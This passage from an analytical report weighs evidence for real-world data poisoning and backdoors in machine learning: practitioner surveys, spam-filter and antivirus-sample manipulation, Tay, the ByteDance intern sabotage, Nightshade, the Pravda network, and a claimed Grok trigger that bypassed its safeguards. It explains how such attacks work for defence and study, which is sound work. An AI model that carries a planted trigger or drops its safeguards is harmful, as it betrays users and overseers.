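| Nothing usable, such as "no details" | 9 |
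| Data breach | 6 |
| Ordinary security incident, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |

Only five people described an attack on machine learning, and two of the three who described evasion doubted that it was intentional. The 17.3% is therefore not the share of practitioners who have faced such attacks.

One of the two poisoning reports describes only that somebody had retrained systems to give false outputs. In the other, employees of a partner firm, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. As insiders with control over the labels, they needed none of the techniques in the research literature.

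Two in 139 is 1.4%. The usual exact method gives a 95% interval by finding the rate $p$ at which two or more reports would have only a 2.5% chance, and the rate at which two or fewer would:

$$\sum_{k=2}^{139}\binom{139}{k}p^k(1-p)^{139-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{139}{k}p^k(1-p)^{139-k}=0.025$$

The range is about 0.2% to 5.1%. It allows for chance but not for how the researchers found their respondents or coded the answers. If all nine unusable descriptions were of poisoning, the share would be 11 in 139, or 7.9%. If the vague report was not of poisoning, the share would be 1 in 139, or 0.7%.

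Grosse and colleagues used a convenience sample, recruiting first from their own contacts and then from online communities, including one for users of a software library that tests attacks on machine learning. People there are probably more likely than average to notice poisoning or to take an interest in the questionnaire, which pushes the estimate up. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they knew too little, had never encountered the problem or thought it irrelevant to their work, and their absence also pushes the estimate up. The inclusion of about 35 academics without industry experience pushes it down, as does the absence of one person who declined because of confidentiality.

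The 1.4% is also not a rate per year or per company, because the question had no time limit and several respondents may have worked for the same employer. It is best read as a sign that poisoning that practitioners recognise is uncommon.

Answers to other questions fit that reading. When the researchers asked about the most pressing security challenges, before naming any attack, respondents mentioned poisoning seven times and ordinary security problems such as access control 35 times. About half the respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it was likely or very likely.

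As a check, the survey included a made-up attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still said they were highly concerned about it. Stated concern about an unfamiliar attack is evidently a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

Some respondents had also seen the effects of poisoning without an attacker. One said that a badly configured filter had made one family of malware so common in the training data that a new model performed worse than the previous one. A company that sees only the drop in performance could easily misjudge whether an accident or an attack caused it.

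### Why respondents thought poisoning irrelevant

Grosse and colleagues also asked respondents why they considered poisoning relevant or irrelevant. The most common argument for irrelevance, given 14 times, was that outsiders had no access to the training data. Other arguments were that the attack did not fit the application (nine answers), that nobody was likely to have a motive (eight), and that people curated or checked the data (five). One of the nine answers about fit came from a respondent who used data from clinical studies run by their own organisation.

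These arguments concern whether an attacker could get poison into the data and whether the attack would be worthwhile, which the laboratory experiments mostly don't test. But the respondents could be wrong, particularly about access. The labellers who sabotaged data already had permission to access it, and a database may already contain poisoned material from the web when a company locks it.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about access to their AI systems for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Third parties could not access the training data according to 71.6% of respondents, while 6.6% said the data were publicly accessible. To use a backdoor, an attacker who can only tamper with data needs access to both the training data and the inputs to the finished model, and only 4.7% said that outsiders had both.

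Even 4.7% may overstate how often direct tampering is possible, because the survey asked about access without specifying permission to make changes. Anyone can read a published dataset, but usually only its maintainers can edit it.

More systems could be poisoned indirectly, by an attacker who tampers with a public data source and has no access to the company's own copy of the data. Among the practitioners who kept their training data closed, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, including 17.4% who took more than half, and 47.1% used no public data.

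The same survey compares these answers with 16 papers on poisoning, 13 of which assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. The other three assumed more. Most respondents fell outside the 10% to 30% range because they took either very little or a great deal of their data from public sources. An attacker would also control only a fraction of the outside data. This is a strong objection to experiments in which the attacker must poison a large fraction of the training data, but a weaker one to experiments on simple backdoors, where the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share.

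Nearly half of respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used none. Far more practitioners therefore depend on a model supplier than leave their training data open. The survey did not cover how well respondents knew their suppliers, which matters because a model from a large company is presumably safer than an anonymous upload.

Newer surveys add little. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, recruiting them at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. Respondents with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but a machine learning background made no significant difference.

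With 12 people and six comparisons, some of these findings could easily be due to chance. The researchers counted p-values below 0.05 as significant, but a standard correction for six tests would lower that threshold to about 0.008, and only one of their three significant results would pass. Kakkad and colleagues also found that four respondents saw security problems in a type of network that only one of them had used. Such answers are useful for planning courses, which was the study's purpose, but they can't show how often attacks happen.

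### Four questions for an incident report

News reports use "poisoning" for almost any attempt to interfere with an AI system. Four questions help to separate the cases:

1. Did someone alter the training data?
2. Did they do it to make a model misbehave?
3. Did the model change as a result?
4. Did the changed behaviour depend on a trigger?

An incident counts as successful poisoning if the answers to questions 1 to 3 are yes, and as a backdoor planted by poisoning if the answer to question 4 is also yes. A supplier could also plant a backdoor by editing a model directly, in which case the answer to question 1 would be no. None of the incidents below is a confirmed backdoor of either kind.

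The sabotage by data labellers passes questions 1 to 3 if the survey respondent's account is accurate. The sabotage involved no trigger, and nobody outside the company has been able to check the account.

### Spam filters

Spammers have tried to manipulate spam filters for more than two decades, because the filters learn from messages that spammers write. A Bayesian spam filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the counts for the words in a new message. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed attempts to defeat such filters. He developed one himself.

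Many of these attempts were evasion, in which the spammer added innocent words to a message to get it past the filter without changing the filter's training. Such an attempt becomes poisoning only if the filter later learns from the message. If users mark it as spam, for instance, the filter starts to count the innocent words against legitimate mail. In one test that Graham-Cumming describes, adding common English words to spam reduced the share of flagged messages that were spam from 84% to 67%.

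He also devised an attack of his own on a filter that retrained itself on every message, using its own verdicts as labels. Suppose a word appears in $c$ of the $N$ spam messages seen so far. The filter estimates the word's frequency in spam as $c/N$. The attacker then sends $m$ spam messages that each contain a single invented word, and the estimate becomes

$$\frac{c}{N+m}$$

With 100 such messages for every real one, the estimate can fall to as little as 1/101 of its old value, so typical spam words count for less.

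The attack lowered the filter's detection rate from 99.80% to just under 97%, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 pieces of spam delivered, or about 3,400 messages for each one. Deleting rare words from the filter's database would have stopped it. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

He also noticed that companies' opinions matched the products they sold. Two firms that sold non-Bayesian filters claimed that poisoning worked, while a firm that sold a Bayesian filter said that spammers tried it very often but that it had little effect.

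In a 2008 laboratory study, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a Bayesian spam filter, useless. They also showed that an attacker could block particular messages that a victim was expecting. The researchers inserted the attack messages themselves, so the study is not a field case.

Google's account of Gmail is better evidence of what spammers do. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes attacks he and his colleagues at Google had observed, in which advanced groups of spammers regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let similar messages through. Google counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

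This is a first-hand report from the company under attack, and it leaves little doubt about the attackers' purpose. It does not show how many false reports reached the training data or whether the filter ever changed. Bursztein recommends limits on how much any user can contribute, comparisons between each new classifier and the previous one, and a fixed set of test messages that a classifier must label correctly before release. Each makes it harder for false reports to degrade the filter. The spammers used no trigger because they wanted ordinary spam to get through.

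Bursztein also counts a 2017 incident as poisoning. Users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews of CNN's app to push down its ranking. This manipulated the app's ratings, but nothing in his account indicates that it changed a trained model.

### Tay

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and expected it to improve by talking to people. Within 24 hours it was posting offensive messages. The usual explanation, which Kakkad and colleagues repeat, is that Tay retrained itself on the abuse that users sent it.

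In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016), the company did not disclose exactly what the vulnerability was. The same report gives a simpler explanation for some of the messages: people had asked Tay to repeat what they wrote.

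A program can repeat a sentence without learning from it. The Hacker News adds that some of the offensive replies were Tay's own. These might have come from learning, from earlier training data or from the conversation in progress, but nobody outside Microsoft can tell which without the company's records. The attack was deliberate, but it is unclear whether users altered any training data or changed the model. Users' requests to repeat a sentence were not backdoor triggers, because no attacker had planted that behaviour.

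### Doctored files for antivirus companies

Antivirus companies share samples of suspicious files, partly through VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many products. In 2015, Reuters reported allegations by two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab that the company had abused this system, spending more than ten years tricking competitors into treating harmless files as malicious (iTnews, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*).

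The method they described resembles targeted poisoning. An engineer takes an important, harmless file, adds malicious code to it and submits the altered copy anonymously. Competitors' products correctly flag the copy and, if it looks enough like the original, start to flag the original too. Feature-collision attacks on image classifiers work in much the same way, using poisoned pictures to change how the classifier labels a target photograph.

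Kaspersky denied the allegations and said an unknown party had done the same to it in November 2012. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security journalist's blog, reports that the company's chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, called the story "complete BS".

Both sides agree about an earlier, public experiment, in which Kaspersky told VirusTotal around 2010 that ten harmless files were malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared the files dangerous. Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity it had run a similar test, but had openly described its files as clean. Both companies said they wanted to expose vendors who copied other people's verdicts, which is a different motive from sabotage. Still, the test shows how easily a false label could spread.

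There is independent evidence that someone sent doctored files, but it does not identify the sender. In March 2013, many Microsoft customers complained that their antivirus program had quarantined printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's malware research, told Reuters that someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the legitimate printer file, and that his team later found thousands of altered files. AVG, another antivirus company, described waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years. An Avast executive suspected malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident.

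Of all the named incidents, this one most clearly harmed ordinary users. Someone deliberately supplied misleading samples, and the detectors then gave wrong answers about files that nobody had touched. Whether the samples counted as training data is less certain, because antivirus products of the time also used databases of known malicious code and rules for similar files, and the reports do not say that a trained classifier made the mistake. The case had no trigger, but it passes questions 1 to 3 if question 1 covers any data from which a detector takes its rules.

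The doctored files made harmless programs look dangerous, the reverse of the backdoors that Severi and colleagues later planted in malware detectors.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously" interfering with the training of an AI model. Social-media posts before the announcement had claimed that the intern injected code and altered parameters on a group of computers used for training (Fortune, 2024).

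ByteDance disputed much of this. It said its large language models were unaffected and denied that the damage exceeded $10 million, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. The intern had worked on advertising technology, not in the company's AI laboratory. Lv reports in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* that malicious code disrupted the training of one model, and that ByteDance said the project was unaffected.

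The company nevertheless sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), as Wency Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The company accuses him of tampering with code.

None of these accounts mentions altered training data or a trigger. ByteDance's intern interfered with the training process, so the intern's access was closer to that of a malicious trainer than to that of someone who posts images online. The case shows that an insider can gain access to a large company's training system and misuse it, but not that outsiders can poison data. Someone with the same access and more patience might have tried to plant a backdoor instead of disrupting the training run.

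### Poisoning as protest

Some people now poison data openly. Nightshade, a tool developed at the University of Chicago, makes small changes to an artist's images so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong associations. Its developers have shown that this works in laboratory tests. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement whose supporters want to fill the web with misleading text and images to make future models less useful.

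These tools are explicitly meant to poison models, and anyone can download the altered images. But TechRadar names no deployed model that behaves differently because of them, and it points out that AI companies filter and review data before training. The number of people who use a poisoning tool measures how many have tried to poison a model, not how much poison reaches one or survives until release.

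Most of this activity is also meant to lower the general quality of models or change what they learn ordinary words to mean. Large amounts of clean data dilute poison that only lowers quality, so a movement that wants to make every chatbot worse will find it difficult.

TechRadar suggests that specialised systems in hospitals and banks are more attractive targets because they learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. That is plausible if outsiders can contribute to the data. But the practitioner who relied on in-house clinical studies also had a narrow dataset, and called poisoning irrelevant because outsiders could hardly interfere with it.

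### Learning from the web or looking things up

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. The program adds the pages it finds to the user's question, and the model uses them without any change to its parameters. A false statement in the answer may therefore come from one of these pages, even if the training data were clean. Attackers can exploit this too, but it is not data poisoning in the sense used here.

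The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network and sometimes cited its articles. Some commentators concluded that the network's operators were "grooming" language models by filling their training data with propaganda.

When a chatbot cites an article, that is stronger evidence that it found the article through web search than that it was trained on it. For an obscure question, the network's pages may be among the few that a search can find, so a chatbot could repeat them without any special effort by the operators. To test whether training played a part, researchers would need to turn off web search and compare versions of a model trained before and after the articles appeared. Even if the answers changed, that would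 not prove that the operators published the pages with AI models in mind, because people can read them too.

Of the claims here, only the one about Grok, xAI's chatbot, involves something like a trigger. In 2025, users claimed that Grok 4 dropped its safeguards when a prompt contained the online name of a well-known author of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. The proposed explanation was that Grok had learned from posts on X, where the name appears next to many jailbreaks.

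If that is right, the behaviour works like a backdoor. But Grok can also search X while it answers, and might find the jailbreaks there. The model might also have learned who the person is, and respond to the name as if it were a request to play along. The posts may not have been an attack on the training data, since their author and his followers had good reason to share jailbreaks with one another. A convincing test would require turning off the search, comparing the name with similar invented names over many prompts, and looking for the posts in the training data, which only xAI could do.

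### How the cases compare

| Incident | Training data altered? | To make a model misbehave? | Model changed? | Trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers' sabotage (survey reply) | Yes, reportedly | Yes, reportedly | Yes, reportedly | No |
| False "not spam" reports to Gmail | Probably | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Tay | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Doctored antivirus samples | Yes, on a broad definition | Yes | Yes, detectors gave wrong verdicts | No |
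| ByteDance | Not reported | Yes | Training disrupted | Not reported |
| Nightshade and the protest movement | Yes, if developers collect it | Yes | Not shown | No |
| Pravda network | Possibly | Disputed | Not shown | No |
| Grok and the jailbreaker's name | Possibly | Unclear | Disputed | Claimed |

None of the eight cases passes all four questions. Two may pass questions 1 to 3, but one rests on a single anonymous survey answer and the other may not have involved a trained model. The searches for poisoned datasets and backdoored public models also found no confirmed attack of this kind.

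The attackers in these incidents also differ from those in most research. Company insiders or hired workers carried out two of the incidents, and the spammers and suppliers of doctored files used channels that were open to them by design. None of these attackers is known to have computed poisoned examples with a substitute network, as many laboratory attackers do.

### Why the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

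A successful backdoor barely changes a network's ordinary behaviour, so its victim may never look for it, and many would not know how. Of the 25 organisations that gave Kumar and colleagues a usable answer in 2020, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and security engineers mostly could not detect an attack on them. Detection has since improved, but even the newer detectors produce many false alarms when backdoors are rare.

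Suppose attackers have planted $N$ backdoors, and the chance that someone finds, recognises and publishes any one of them is $d$. If the cases are independent, the probability that no case has become public is roughly

$$e^{-Nd}$$

If there are $N$ backdoors and each has probability $d$ of coming to light, the chance that none is reported is roughly $e^{-Nd}$, which stays above 5% as long as $Nd$ is less than 3. An empty record is therefore compatible with up to $3/d$ backdoors, which is about six if half of them come to light and 300 if one in a hundred does. Nobody knows $d$, so the empty record does not give a useful upper limit.

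Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement could embarrass them, alarm customers and help other attackers. Laws that require reports of AI incidents mostly cover serious harm, which a backdoor doesn't cause if the company removes it before anyone uses it. Even a company that talks to the press may not investigate fully. When Microsoft found the doctored files, Batchelder told his staff not to try to identify the culprit, because he cared more about fixing the weakness.

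The public record can also exaggerate the threat. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and one incident can look like several when others retell it. The following three sources mention poisoning but add no new incidents. Securelist, a site run by Kaspersky, uses the Gmail attacks as its example when it discusses the risk to Kaspersky's own spam filter. Grosse and colleagues cite their 2022 survey as evidence of poisoning in the wild, but that evidence is the same two replies. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) lists data poisoning among the security concerns for deployed systems, but it draws on published reports, not interviews.

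The lack of reported incidents is stronger evidence against some attacks than others. A successful availability attack makes a product visibly worse, so people would probably notice many such attacks, even if they blamed bad data at first. A criminal who repeatedly used a backdoor to commit fraud would leave victims and unexplained losses for investigators to trace, but a backdoor that someone had planted and not yet used would leave neither.
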